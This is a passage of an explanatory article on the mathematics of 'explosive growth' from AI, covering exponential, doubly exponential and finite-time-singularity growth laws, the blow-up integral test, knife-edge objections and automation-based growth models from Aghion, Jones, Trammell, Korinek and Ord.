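# What "explosive growth" can mean mathematically: faster exponentials, rising growth rates and finite-time singularities

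## Growth rates, doubling times and three meanings of "explosive"

Economists and forecasters use "explosive growth" to describe one possible effect of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a world economy that grows many times faster than it does today. The term can refer to three kinds of growth curve. The growth rate can rise to a higher level and stay there, it can keep rising without end, or output can pass every finite number before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Writers often don't say which curve they mean, although the three imply very different economies in any given year.

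### Growth rates and doubling times

Most of these forecasts concern gross world product (GWP), the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. The World Bank estimates that GWP was about $133 trillion in 2015 and $180 trillion in 2025, adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries. A quantity's growth rate is its change per unit of time divided by its level. The average growth rate between two observations is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by the number of years between them. For GWP from 2015 to 2025, this is ln(180/133)/10, or 3.0% a year.

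This is a continuous rate, which treats growth as compounding at every instant. Official statistics normally use annual rates, the percentage by which one year's output exceeds the previous year's. The International Monetary Fund put annual world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expects 3.1% in 2026, as ABC News reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In continuous terms those rates are 3.4% and just under 3.1%. The difference hardly matters at today's rates, but it does at higher ones. Annual growth of 30% is a continuous rate of about 26%, and a continuous rate of 30% adds 35% to output in a year. Rates below are continuous unless labeled "annual".

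The doubling time is how long a quantity would take to double if it kept growing at its present rate. It equals ln 2, about 0.693, divided by that rate, which gives 23 years at 3% and a little over two years at 30%. If the growth rate is changing, the next doubling may take more or less time than this.

Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. If output starts at Y₀ and grows at rate g, then after t years it is Y = Y₀e^(gt). Taking logarithms gives ln Y = ln Y₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g, so exponential growth is straight on a logarithmic scale. Equal heights on that scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100, and exponential growth takes the same time to cover each.

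A logarithmic scale guards against the common mistake of reading larger yearly increases as a rising growth rate. On an ordinary scale, every growing exponential eventually looks nearly vertical, and the point where it seems to take off depends only on how many years the chart covers. An economy of size 1 that grows at a steady 3% adds 0.03 in its first year and about 0.08 in year 33, though its growth rate has not changed. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the curve is the growth rate, so a steeper straight line means a faster exponential and an upward bend means a rising growth rate.

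### Three curves under one word

*Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) lists the ways AI could affect growth in standard models. AI could lower the growth rate, perhaps below zero. It could raise the rate permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised it from near zero to over 2% a year. It could make the growth rate rise continuously, without bound, over time. Or it could speed growth up so quickly that output becomes infinite in finite time.

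*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, names the two accelerating cases. In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates "increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time", and output is also finite on every date. In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Output grows past any given number as that date approaches, and the model gives no value for output on the date itself.

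Both types are superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that improve their successors, equivalently defines a superexponential curve as one that eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord also shows that a curve can do this without reaching a singularity, which is the Type I case.

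People use the word "singularity" for both types of explosion. Aghion and colleagues observe that writers who predict a date for "the singularity" disagree about what happens on that date. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, in 1993, seems to have had in mind a Type II explosion, where the growth curve ends at that date. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who chose a date around 2045, seems to mean the start of a Type I regime.

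In a later version of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) sort a dozen automation scenarios by their long-run growth. Four lead to a higher growth rate. Four lead to double-exponential growth, a Type I explosion in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Two lead to hyperbolic growth, the best-known path to a Type II explosion, in which the growth rate is proportional to a positive power of the level. One of the remaining two could lead to either a higher growth rate or double-exponential growth, and the other has no clear direction. The counts depend on which models economists happened to write down, so they are not probabilities. But the scenarios do show that ordinary growth economics can produce all three curves, and that modest changes in assumptions move a model from one to another.

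Economists can use the Type II label without believing that output will become infinite. Trammell and Korinek call infinite output physically impossible, and say the same of exponential growth that lasts forever. They do take seriously an economy that resembles one of these benchmarks for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal singularity. Physical impossibility is therefore a poor reason for rejecting Type II models in particular, because it counts just as much against the steady 3% growth that most long-range economic projections assume.

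### One economy on four paths

In this example, output starts at 1 and is initially growing at 3% a year, close to the world's actual rate. Four paths from that starting point illustrate the differences.

On Path A the growth rate stays at 3%. On Path B it jumps at once to 30%, which many forecasters use as the threshold for "explosive", and stays there. On Path C the growth rate gains one percentage point every year, so it is 0.03 + 0.01t in year t. Adding up those rates over time gives output of exp(0.03t + 0.005t²). On Path D the growth rate is 0.03 times output, so it is 3% when output is 1, 6% when output is 2 and 30% when output is 10. Output is therefore 1/(1 − 0.03t), which becomes infinite after 33.3 years, when the denominator reaches zero.

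| Path | Growth rate | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 33 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% throughout | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | exponential |
| B | 30% throughout | 20 | 403 | 8,103 | 19,930 | faster exponential |
| C | 3%, plus one point each year | 2.2 | 13.5 | 221 | 623 | Type I |
| D | 0.03 × output | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | 100 | Type II |

On a logarithmic scale, A and B are straight lines, and B is ten times as steep as A. C is a parabola that keeps getting steeper. D stays close to A for a long time and then turns vertical.

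Path D, the only one with a singularity, is the slowest of the three "explosive" paths for almost the whole period. After twenty years its output is 2.5, against 1.8 with no explosion, and it is growing at 7.5% a year while Path C is growing at 23%. Its growth rate does not pass Path C's until year 30.3, when both are about 33%. Its output passes Path C's about eighteen days before the singularity and Path B's about thirteen hours before it.

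Path D eventually overtakes the other paths because it exceeds every finite number before year 33.3, when Path C is only about 700 and Path B about 22,000. The timing depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If Path D had started with a growth rate of 10%, it would have reached its singularity in year 10, well ahead of Path C. Knowing that a path is "Type II" is therefore enough to tell that it will eventually be the largest, but predicting the size of the economy in twenty years also requires the starting growth rate and the strength of the feedback.

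Something similar holds between Paths B and C. Path C's growth rate reaches 30% in year 27, but Path B has such a lead by then that Path C does not catch up until year 54, when both economies are almost eleven million times their original size. No real economy is likely to get that far on either path, so it may never matter in practice that a Type I curve overtakes every exponential.

Most of Path D's growth also happens in a very short time. Output takes nearly seventeen years to double for the first time, but it later goes from 10 to 100 in three years and from 100 to 1,000 in under four months. Ord points out that a hyperbola may describe a process for only a short time but over a very large range of sizes. If something stopped Path D in year 33, four months before the singularity, the economy would already have grown a hundredfold, with nine-tenths of that increase coming in the last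 three years.

### A growth rate that rises towards a limit

A rising growth rate counts as a Type I explosion only if it rises without bound. A rate can rise every year forever and still approach a finite limit.

In a gradual version of Path B, the growth rate again starts at 3% and rises toward 30%, but the remaining gap closes at a rate of 10% a year. Growth is 20% in year 10, 26% in year 20 and just under 29% in year 30, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 30%. In the long run output grows at the same rate as on Path B, at about one-fifteenth of the level. Growth is then effectively exponential, with a doubling time of a little over two years, so this path is neither Type I nor Type II.

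Over the first decade, however, the growth rate rises more on this path than on Path C, which is a Type I explosion but has reached only 13% growth by year 10. An economist with ten years of data would see both growth rates rising and might well mistake the bounded one for the unbounded one. The yearly increases in the growth rate offer a clue, because they shrink on the gradual path and stay at one percentage point on Path C. But this clue is weak when the data are noisy, and increases that have held steady for ten years may start to shrink in the eleventh.

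The doubling time is fixed on an exponential path. If the growth rate rises towards a limit, the doubling time falls towards a floor above zero, here 2.3 years. If growth is superexponential, the doubling time falls towards zero under both Type I and Type II. Ord therefore warns that we cannot tell from a doubling time that falls towards zero whether a singularity lies ahead.

Trammell and Korinek describe a model with this kind of limit. Research speeds up as the number of researchers grows, but only to a maximum pace, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Automated researchers can move the economy towards that pace sooner, but not beyond it.

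*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of AI up to 2030 under assumptions it calls modest, substantial and extreme. In the extreme scenario, annual GDP growth climbs to 15% by 2030, and GDP ends up 32% higher than it would be without AI. This climb could be the start of any of the three curves, so a few years of acceleration don't show which one an economy is on. Korinek, Jones and colleagues say their model cannot produce a singularity (Type II) because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. They do not run it past 2030, largely because it does not account for rapid advances in robotics, so it cannot show whether growth would level off at some high rate or keep rising.

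### What to ask of a claim

To label a claim about explosive growth correctly, one must answer several questions, preferably in this order.

1. Does the growth law, the equation that gives the speed of growth at each level, carry the quantity to infinity at a finite date? The test is the blow-up condition: the times needed for all further increases must add up to a finite total.
2. Which assumptions about production, research and automation lead to that growth law?
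3. Which quantity is accelerating? GWP, output per person and the abilities of AI systems can follow different curves at the same time.
4. How long does one round of the feedback take, from an improvement to the next improvement it makes possible, and can that time shrink towards zero?
5. If the date of a singularity comes from a curve fitted to past data, how firmly do the data fix it?
6. Would a series of exponentials, each faster than the one before, fit the same history as well as a single accelerating curve?
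7. What growth rate counts as explosive, and for how long must it last?
8. What ceiling will the quantity run into, and how far above the present level does it lie?

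## Testing whether a growth law reaches infinity

A growth law for output Y is an equation of the form dY/dt = f(Y), where dY/dt is the speed of growth (the amount output gains per year) and f is a function of the current level of output. The growth rate is the speed divided by the level, f(Y)/Y. Path A grows at a steady 3%, so f(Y) = 0.03Y. Path D's growth rate is 0.03 times output, so f(Y) = 0.03Y². The two laws differ only in the exponent of Y, but Path D reaches infinity in 33.3 years and Path A never does.

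### When the growth rate is a power of the level

Most models of explosive growth use a power law, in which the growth rate is proportional to Y^ε. If output starts at 1 and first grows at rate g₀, the law is

dY/dt = g₀Y^(1+ε).

The feedback exponent ε sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. Writers on AI often use the total exponent r = 1 + ε instead, so r = 1 corresponds to ε = 0.

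The easiest way to solve the equation is to follow Y^(−ε) in place of Y. By the chain rule, its speed is −εY^(−ε−1) times dY/dt. Putting in the growth law cancels every power of Y and leaves −εg₀, which is a constant. So Y^(−ε) starts at 1 and moves in a straight line, 1 − εg₀t, which means that

Y = (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε).

If ε is positive, the line falls to zero at t* = 1/(εg₀), and output passes every finite number before that date. If ε is negative, the line rises forever and the growth rate falls. For example, ε = −0.5 gives Y = (1 + 0.015t)², and the growth rate drops from 3% to 2% in 33 years. If ε is zero, growth is exponential.

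The formula also implies that, at every date, the years left until the singularity equal 1/(ε × the current growth rate). With ε = 1, an economy growing at 3% a year is about 33 years from its singularity, and one growing at 30% is a little over three years away.

The growth rate at output 2Y is 2^ε times the rate at output Y, so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. Times that shrink by a constant factor have a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The time left in that period shrinks by the same factor with each doubling.

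| ε | Singularity | Growth rate reaches 30% | Output at that point | First doubling takes | Each later doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 33 | year 30 | 10 | 16.7 years | 50% |
| 0.5 | year 67 | year 60 | 100 | 19.5 years | 71% |
| 0.1 | year 333 | year 300 | 10 billion | 22.3 years | 93% |

All three economies start at 3% growth. Under the growth law, the growth rate rises tenfold when Y^ε = 10, so the output column shows 10^(1/ε). With weak feedback, the economy has to become enormous before its growth looks explosive, and it may reach a limit long before then. Weak feedback is also hard to detect, since at ε = 0.1 the first doubling takes only about nine months less than it would at a constant 3%.

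The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through this limit in an exchange with Kurzweil and Vinge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he describes his surprise that merely raising the exponent r from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. As r falls toward 1, the singularity moves further into the future, but it disappears only when r is exactly 1.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the case ε = 1 to estimate when an AI singularity would occur. Human engineers first improve AI at a constant rate of 46% a year, doubling its level every 18 months. Once AI matches them at engineering, its growth rate becomes proportional to its own level, and the singularity comes 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years later. Kendiukhov assumes that AI starts at a hundredth of the human level in 2019, so reaching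 the human level takes ten years and the whole process about twelve. He treats this as an illustration and a lower bound. The length of the last stage depends on ε as well as on the starting rate, and at ε = 0.5 it would be 4.3 years.

### Adding up the time that growth takes

The power law is only one family of growth laws. Ord gives a test that works for any f. At level Y, output grows at speed f(Y), so a small gain dY takes a time of dY/f(Y). Adding up these times from the starting level Y₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

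t* = ∫ dY/f(Y), from Y₀ to ∞.

If the integral is finite, the quantity passes every finite level before t*. If the integral is infinite, the quantity may grow without limit, but it is finite on every date. Ord calls the requirement that the integral be finite the blow-up condition.

f must also be positive at every level from Y₀ upwards. The law f(Y) = 0.03Y² − 0.04 is almost identical to Path D's when output is large. But an economy that starts at 1 has a speed of −0.01, so it shrinks and never reaches the levels where feedback would drive output to infinity.

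For Path D, the integral of 1/(0.03Y²) from 1 to infinity is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years. For Path A, the time needed to reach level Y is ln Y/0.03, which has no upper limit. Ord studies a case between these two laws, A log A, where A is a measure of AI capability and log is the natural logarithm.

A growth law has a finite-time singularity if its successive doubling times add up to a finite total. The time a doubling takes is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the growth rate. Under A², the growth rate doubles whenever A doubles, so successive doublings take times in the ratio 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 2. Under A log A, the growth rate is proportional to log A, which rises by the same amount with every doubling, so the times are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is the harmonic series, whose sum has no limit, although its first million terms add up to only about 14.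 Under A(log A)², the times are roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. The doubling time shrinks towards zero under all three laws, but only A² and A(log A)² have a singularity.

The exact calculation substitutes u = log A. The integral of 1/(A log A) becomes the integral of 1/u, which is log u and grows without limit. The integral of 1/(A(log A)²) becomes the integral of 1/u², which is finite.

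Under the law dA/dt = A log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and the solution is A = A₀^(e^t). If A₀ is above 1, this is doubly exponential growth, a Type I explosion. An economy that starts at 1 would never grow under this law, because log 1 is zero. Adding 1 to the logarithm, as in one of Moravec's equations, fixes this. With initial growth of 3%, the law becomes dY/dt = 0.03Y(1 + log Y), and its solution is Y = exp(e^(0.03t) − 1). Squaring the bracket gives Y = exp(1/(1 − 0.03t) − 1), which has a singularity in year 33.3, the same date as in Path D.

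Output in the doubly exponential economy is 2.3 in year 20, 4.3 in year 30 and 5.4 in year 33. On Path D it is 2.5, 10 and 100 in those years, and in the economy with the squared bracket it is 4.5, about 8,100 and about 10^43. Ord points out that a law like A(log A)² outgrows every hyperbola but is less "explosive", because less of the growth falls in the final moment. At the other extreme, e^A lags behind every hyperbola until the last instant but still reaches infinity at the same time.

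A shortened version of Ord's table shows where the line falls. It leaves out constants, and t* is the date of the singularity.

| Speed of growth f(A) | Path A(t) | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | no |
| √A | t² | no |
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A log A log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | no |
| A log A (log(log A))² | e^(e^(1/(t* − t))) | yes |
| A(log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
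| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |
| A³ | 1/√(t* − t) | yes |
| e^A | −log(t* − t) | yes |

Path C, whose growth rate gains one percentage point a year, lies between A and A log A. Its growth rate is √(0.0009 + 0.02 log Y), so for large Y it rises with the square root of log Y. Any law whose growth rate is proportional to a power of log A has a singularity if and only if that power is above 1.

Ord lists an endless family of laws, each with one more nested logarithm than the last. None of them has a singularity, but raising the last factor in any of them to a power above 1 creates one. Kendiukhov notes that for this reason there is no boundary function against which to compare every law. A law has a singularity if f grows at least as fast as A^(1+s) for some positive s, but this condition is not necessary, since A(log A)² grows more slowly than all of those powers and still has a singularity. Upward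 curvature in f is not enough, since A log A curves upwards everywhere and has no singularity.

Feedback often involves more than one quantity. Kendiukhov's paper includes a pair of equations in which output and AI each grow in proportion to their product. If either were held constant, the other would grow exponentially. But if both start at 1 and the constant in both equations is 0.03, they stay equal, each has a growth rate equal to 0.03 times its own level, and both follow Path D.

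When the two channels have different strengths, the product of their exponents determines whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, shows this for a model in which capital speeds up research and ideas speed up the accumulation of capital. Trammell found an error in the proof that Aghion and colleagues had published for this model, and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones suspected that there was a cleaner proof and got it from ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in December 2025. After a change of variables, the core of the model is two quantities, a and k, where the speed of a is proportional to k^m and the speed of k is proportional to a^n. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that, at high levels, k is proportional to a^((n+1)/(m+1)). The speed of a is therefore proportional to a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1). The blow-up integral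 is finite only if η is above 1, which simplifies to mn > 1. With m = 2 and n = 0.4, there is no singularity, even though doubling k quadruples the speed of a, because a has too weak an effect on the speed of k.

### What a rising growth rate leaves open

A growth rate that rises with the level does not guarantee that a quantity reaches infinity in finite time, so the integral is still needed. Under doubly exponential growth, for example, the growth rate rises with the level, but the quantity is finite at every date. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, points out that a 1994 article by Robert Solow gets this wrong. Solow wrote that if the growth rate of capital increases with the capital stock, the stock becomes infinite in finite time. Growiec also corrects the belief that a quantity must level off if its growth rate falls to zero.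 An economy that gains a constant 0.03 every year has a growth rate that falls towards zero, but it eventually passes every level.

Ord gives an example in which some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the growth rate after t months is about 0.1t, and adding up these rates makes the measure proportional to exp(0.05t²). It rises more than a thousandfold in the first year and by a factor of about three trillion in two years. But it is finite in every month, because a growth rate that depends only on the date, and is finite on every date, cannot produce a singularity.

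The same three growth rates, 10%, 20% and 30% a month, also count against the simplest singular law, a power law. On a power-law path the doubling time is proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it falls linearly to zero. If the growth rate rose from 10% to 20% in one month, half the remaining time would have passed, and the path would reach infinity a month later. A third rate of only 30% is too low for that. Under doubly exponential growth, by contrast, the doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage each month and never reaches zero.

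Measuring returns directly does not settle whether growth reaches infinity either. Economists describe returns by an elasticity, here the percentage by which the speed of growth rises when the level rises by 1%. Under a power law the elasticity is 1 + ε at every level, so a value above 1 implies a singularity. For the doubly exponential economy it is 1 + 1/(1 + log Y), which is 2 when output is 1, as on Path D, 1.30 when output is 10, 1.13 at 1,000 and 1.04 at ten billion. It stays above 1 forever, yet there is no singularity. An economist who measured both economies at the start would find the same growth rate and the same returns. The first doubling would take 17.6 years in the doubly exponential economy and 16.7 on Path D. The difference would be clear only at the second doubling, which would take 11.4 years and 8.3 years respectively.

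A falling elasticity does not rule out a singularity. With the bracket squared, the elasticity is 1 + 2/(1 + log Y), which also falls towards 1, but output still becomes infinite in finite time.

The integral covers all output levels up to infinity, but data cover only a limited range. Suppose an economy grows at 3% until output reaches 1,000, and that from then on its growth rate is 3% times Y/1,000. It grows exponentially for 230 years and reaches infinity 33 years later. A second economy obeys Path D's law up to an output of 1,000 and then keeps whatever growth rate it has. It follows Path D until about twelve days before the singularity, but never reaches infinity in finite time. No measurement below 1,000 would reveal the change in either economy's growth law.

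Ord concludes that an elasticity above 1 is limited evidence for a coming singularity, and one below 1 is limited evidence against. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity has been changing and how much further the generation time (the time one round of feedback takes) can fall. Knowledge of the mechanism matters more than any single measurement, because the mechanism is the only guide to levels that nobody has observed.

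Noise makes the problem worse. Kendiukhov simulates the law with ε = 1 and random shocks. With strong shocks, a process that would otherwise have reached its singularity after 100 periods had not reached it after 200. The shocks also made the simulated hyperbolic growth look exponential, so a growth rate that seems constant may in fact be rising.

### Kurzweil's logarithm and the knife-edge objection

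Kurzweil, who helped popularize the word "singularity", prefers a growth law that doesn't produce one. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, treats knowledge about building computers as a quantity W that grows by feedback. Kurzweil shows that W has a singularity if dW/dt is proportional to any power of W above 1. He rejects these laws in favor of dW/dt = W + W log W, which gives doubly exponential growth.

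One of his reasons is that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But finite resources also rule out endless exponential growth, and doubly exponential growth can exhaust them sooner than a law with a singularity. A hyperbola with ε = 0.1 and an initial growth rate of 3% reaches an output of ten billion in year 300, about 33 years before its singularity. The doubly exponential economy with the same start has an output with more than 3,500 digits by then.

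Another reason is the historical trend. According to *The Singularity Is Near*, computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle of it and every year by the time of writing. These figures show superexponential growth, but not that it was doubly exponential. In doubly exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks by a constant percentage per year, which would make it about 1.7 years at the halfway point. In power-law growth, it falls in a straight line, which gives two years. Three rounded numbers can't settle which curve is right, but if anything they fit the power law better, which Kurzweil rejects.

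Kurzweil's best argument is about the mechanism. He reasons that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. If knowledge works like a network, each addition becomes slightly more useful as the total grows. Ord came to the same law independently and found Kurzweil's version afterwards. In Ord's example, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from each other, so their total contribution is proportional to A log A.

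Growth economists have a standing objection to special cases like this one. Under the power law, growth is exponential only if ε is exactly zero. If ε is slightly positive, there is a finite-time singularity, and if it is slightly negative, the growth rate falls towards zero. Exponential growth is therefore a "knife-edge" case, and there is no obvious reason for ε to be exactly zero. Growiec notes that no data could rule out a small enough deviation. A log A looks like an even more fragile case, because it grows faster than A but more slowly than A^(1+ε) for every positive ε, so no exponent in the power law produces it.

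One response is to look for a reason why the exponent should have exactly the required value. Jones (1998), in *Population and Ideas*, accepts that every growth model is linear somewhere and asks for a convincing justification of that linearity. He finds one in population growth, because people reproduce in proportion to their number. Growiec reports that Solow doubted even this, because birth rates can depend on the size of the population.

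Growiec's own response is that the objection applies too widely. He sets out to show that any smooth growth pattern a modeler fixes in advance, whether exponential, doubly exponential or S-shaped, requires a knife-edge condition. For patterns that grow without limit, he also shows that a tiny extra term can change the outcome completely. If we add 0.000001Y² to Path A's law, the growth rate is still only 3.1% after 230 years, when output has passed 1,000, but output reaches infinity in year 344. If we subtract the same term instead, output levels off at 30,000.

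Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015), in *On knife-edge conditions with unbounded growth*, judge the earlier results on knife-edge conditions unclear and incorrect. Their corrected result is that any model required to produce unbounded long-term growth has a knife-edge condition. This covers both the exponential and A log A. A singular law is no safer from this kind of disturbance, since subtracting 0.000001Y³ from Path D's law also stops output at 30,000. Ord's observation that small changes to f usually don't change the outcome applies to changes that stay small as the level rises, such as a constant factor or a slight wobble.

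Fragility is therefore a poor reason for dismissing one growth law and keeping another. Growiec argued similarly in an earlier paper that containing a linear equation is not a valid reason to reject a growth model. The length of the forecast matters too. With ε = 0.001, the singularity is more than 33,000 years away and the growth rate rises only from 3% to 3.09% in the first thousand years, so a fifty-year forecast can treat growth as exponential.

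Ord gives a different reply to the objection. The claim that A log A is vanishingly unlikely assumes that the true law is a power law and that only its exponent is unknown. Power laws are convenient, but the true law need not be one. Someone who is unsure of the law's form and gives A log A some chance of being right should give doubly exponential growth the same chance.

The reply is correct, but it does not say how large that chance should be. The logarithm widens the range of plausible laws, but the number of researchers must still enter with an exponent of exactly 1 for the growth rate to keep rising without a singularity. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, or good ideas become harder to find, the law might be A^0.95 log A. The growth rate then rises until A reaches about 485 million and falls towards zero after that. With A^1.05 log A, there is a singularity.

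Ord concedes most of this. He calls the zone between exponential and singular growth narrow and accepts that either of those effects could easily push a process out of it. Every equation of the form dA/dt = f(A) assumes that feedback acts instantly, and if it did, he would regard A log A as little more than an interesting footnote. He expects superexponential growth without a singularity mainly because each round of improvement takes time.

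## Finding the growth law in an economic model

To find a growth law, an economist has to say what production needs, which of those inputs the economy can make more of, and how new technology comes about. These assumptions determine how fast output grows at each level of output. Aghion and colleagues' paper shows this by starting with one simple economy and changing only which tasks machines can do. Depending on that choice, the economy follows a faster exponential, a Type I explosion or a Type II explosion.

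### Capital, labor and ideas

Growth models usually have three inputs. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and tools, and it grows when people invest part of each year's output. Labor is the number of workers, which in these models does not rise just because output does. Ideas are knowledge about how to produce things, such as blueprints and software.

If a firm doubles its workers and machines, it can build a second, identical factory and double its output. Economists call this constant returns to scale. Both factories can use the same blueprint, so doubling ideas as well would more than double output. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that economists call this increasing returns.

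A common formula for this is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α),

where A stands for ideas, K for capital and L for labor. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Today it is about a third. At that value, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 26%, while the cost of replacing worn-out machines doubles. Investment alone therefore cannot keep an economy growing, and long-run growth depends on better ideas.

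Suppose ideas improve at rate g and the workforce is constant. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output's growth rate, x, satisfies x = g + αx, which gives x = g/(1 − α). If g is 2% and α is a third, output grows at 3%, as on Path A.

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira proposed reading α as the share of tasks that machines do. Automation then raises the growth rate even if ideas improve no faster, because investment can add machines but not workers. With g still at 2%, the long-run growth rate is 4% if α is a half, 20% if α is 0.9 and 30% if α is 0.933. Each rate is constant, so a single burst of automation moves the economy from Path A to something like Path B, with a delay while capital builds up.

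Aghion and colleagues object that this formula fits history badly. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so the growth rate and capital's share of income should have risen, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth-century United States.

### Automation at a steady pace

Aghion and colleagues drop Zeira's assumption that more output from some tasks can easily make up for less from others. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily this can happen, is 1 in Zeira's formula. They set it below 1, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the other tasks can add to total output. They then assume that machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year.

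Growth settles at a constant rate under these assumptions. In the simulation, the share of tasks that machines do approaches 100%, but capital's share of income rises from zero to only about a third, because machine-made goods become so cheap that spending shifts to the few things people still make. Each year the same number of workers concentrates on fewer tasks, which has the same effect on output as making every worker a little more productive.

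The same reasoning works for research. Aghion and colleagues find that ideas then grow in the long run at the rate

(g_C + g_S)/(1 − φ).

Here g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and g_C is the gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks. Past ideas speed up the search for new ones if the exponent φ is positive, and slow it down if φ is negative, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first.

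If φ is zero and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year without automation. Suppose that machines also take over 1% of the remaining research tasks each year, and that the elasticity of substitution is a half. Concentrating researchers on fewer tasks then adds 2 percentage points to growth, because halving the number of human tasks doubles the researchers on each one and also halves the work that limits everything else. Ideas therefore grow by 3% a year. Machines do 63% of research tasks after a century and 95% after three, but the long-run growth rate is still 3%.

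The steady pace of automation matters. If automation happens once and stops, and φ is below 1, output ends up higher but its long-run growth rate returns to what it was. If automation outpaces investment, there are too few machines to do all the automated tasks. Trammell and Korinek report that capital and labor then become perfect substitutes at the margin, and the economy behaves as though machines could do everything.

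### Machines that can produce everything

If machines can do every task in goods production, labor drops out of the formula and output is Y = AK. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, because a new machine needs no worker. Trammell and Korinek interpret A here as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of capital wears out each year, output grows at the rate

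g + sA − δ.

If ideas stop improving, A and the growth rate are constant, and the economy grows exponentially even if machines have completely replaced workers. If ideas improve at a steady rate, A grows exponentially and the growth rate rises with it, without limit. The growth rate is still finite at every date because A is, so this is a Type I explosion. Aghion and colleagues present it as their first example of a growth explosion.

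Suppose that a unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output a year, people invest a fifth of output, 5% of capital wears out each year and ideas improve by 1% a year. Investment then adds 0.2 × 0.35 = 7% to the capital stock in the first year, so output growth starts at 1 + 7 − 5 = 3%. As ideas improve, the 7% doubles about every 70 years, and the growth rate reaches 30% in year 158. Better machines or higher investment at the start would bring that date much closer. If machines could build copies of themselves four times as fast, growth would start at 24%.

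A fixed resource changes the form of growth. Trammell and Korinek add land to the model and give it 5% of income, more than their figure for the share of all natural resources today. Machines then have an exponent of 0.95 instead of 1, and the long-run growth rate is g/0.05, or 20 times the growth rate of ideas. If ideas improve at 1% a year, the growth rate rises toward a limit of 20%, which makes this a faster exponential instead of Type I growth. Trammell and Korinek regard the difference as a technicality when land's share is so small.

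### Machines that can do all the research

In their second example, Aghion and colleagues leave goods production to people and let machines do all the research. Output is Y = AL, and ideas follow

dA/dt = K A^φ,

where φ is positive. More ideas raise output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital produces more ideas.

The growth rate of ideas is K/A^(1−φ). Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate of capital is sLA/K. Multiplying the two rates cancels K and leaves sLA^φ. Aghion and colleagues show that ideas must eventually grow faster than capital. If the two grew equally fast, the ratio of A to K would be constant, and so would capital's growth rate, but the growth rate of ideas would be rising. The square of the growth rate of ideas is therefore larger than this product, so the growth rate of ideas is larger than a constant times A^(φ/2). This lower bound is a power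 law with a positive feedback exponent, so the model produces a Type II explosion.

The bound in the proof is also the strength of the feedback. On the exact path to the singularity, the growth rate is proportional to A^(φ/2), so ε is φ/2. If research needed only ideas and no capital, ε would be φ, so the time it takes to build up capital halves the feedback. If φ is 1/2, an economy on this path that is growing at 3% is 133 years from its singularity. Its growth rate reaches 30% after 120 years, when output is 10,000 times larger.

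The example works only if φ is positive, and Aghion and colleagues doubt that it is. They call this problem a search limit. Many growth models and much of the evidence suggest that innovation has been getting harder, which points to a low φ. Even with machines doing all the research, this economy grows exponentially if φ is zero, and its growth rate falls towards zero if φ is negative.

Whether AI could raise φ depends on why ideas have become harder to find. One reason may be that each generation of scientists has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. An AI system that can absorb far more than a person would ease that burden. Another may be that earlier researchers have used up the best ideas, in which case AI would be better at finding ideas but would have few left to find.

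### Partial automation

A singularity does not require machines to do everything. In their third example, Aghion and colleagues return to Zeira's formula, where the elasticity of substitution is 1, and let machines do a share α of the tasks in goods production and a share β of those in research. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. Leaving out constants and wear and tear, the growth laws are

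dK/dt = A K^α and dA/dt = K^β A^φ.

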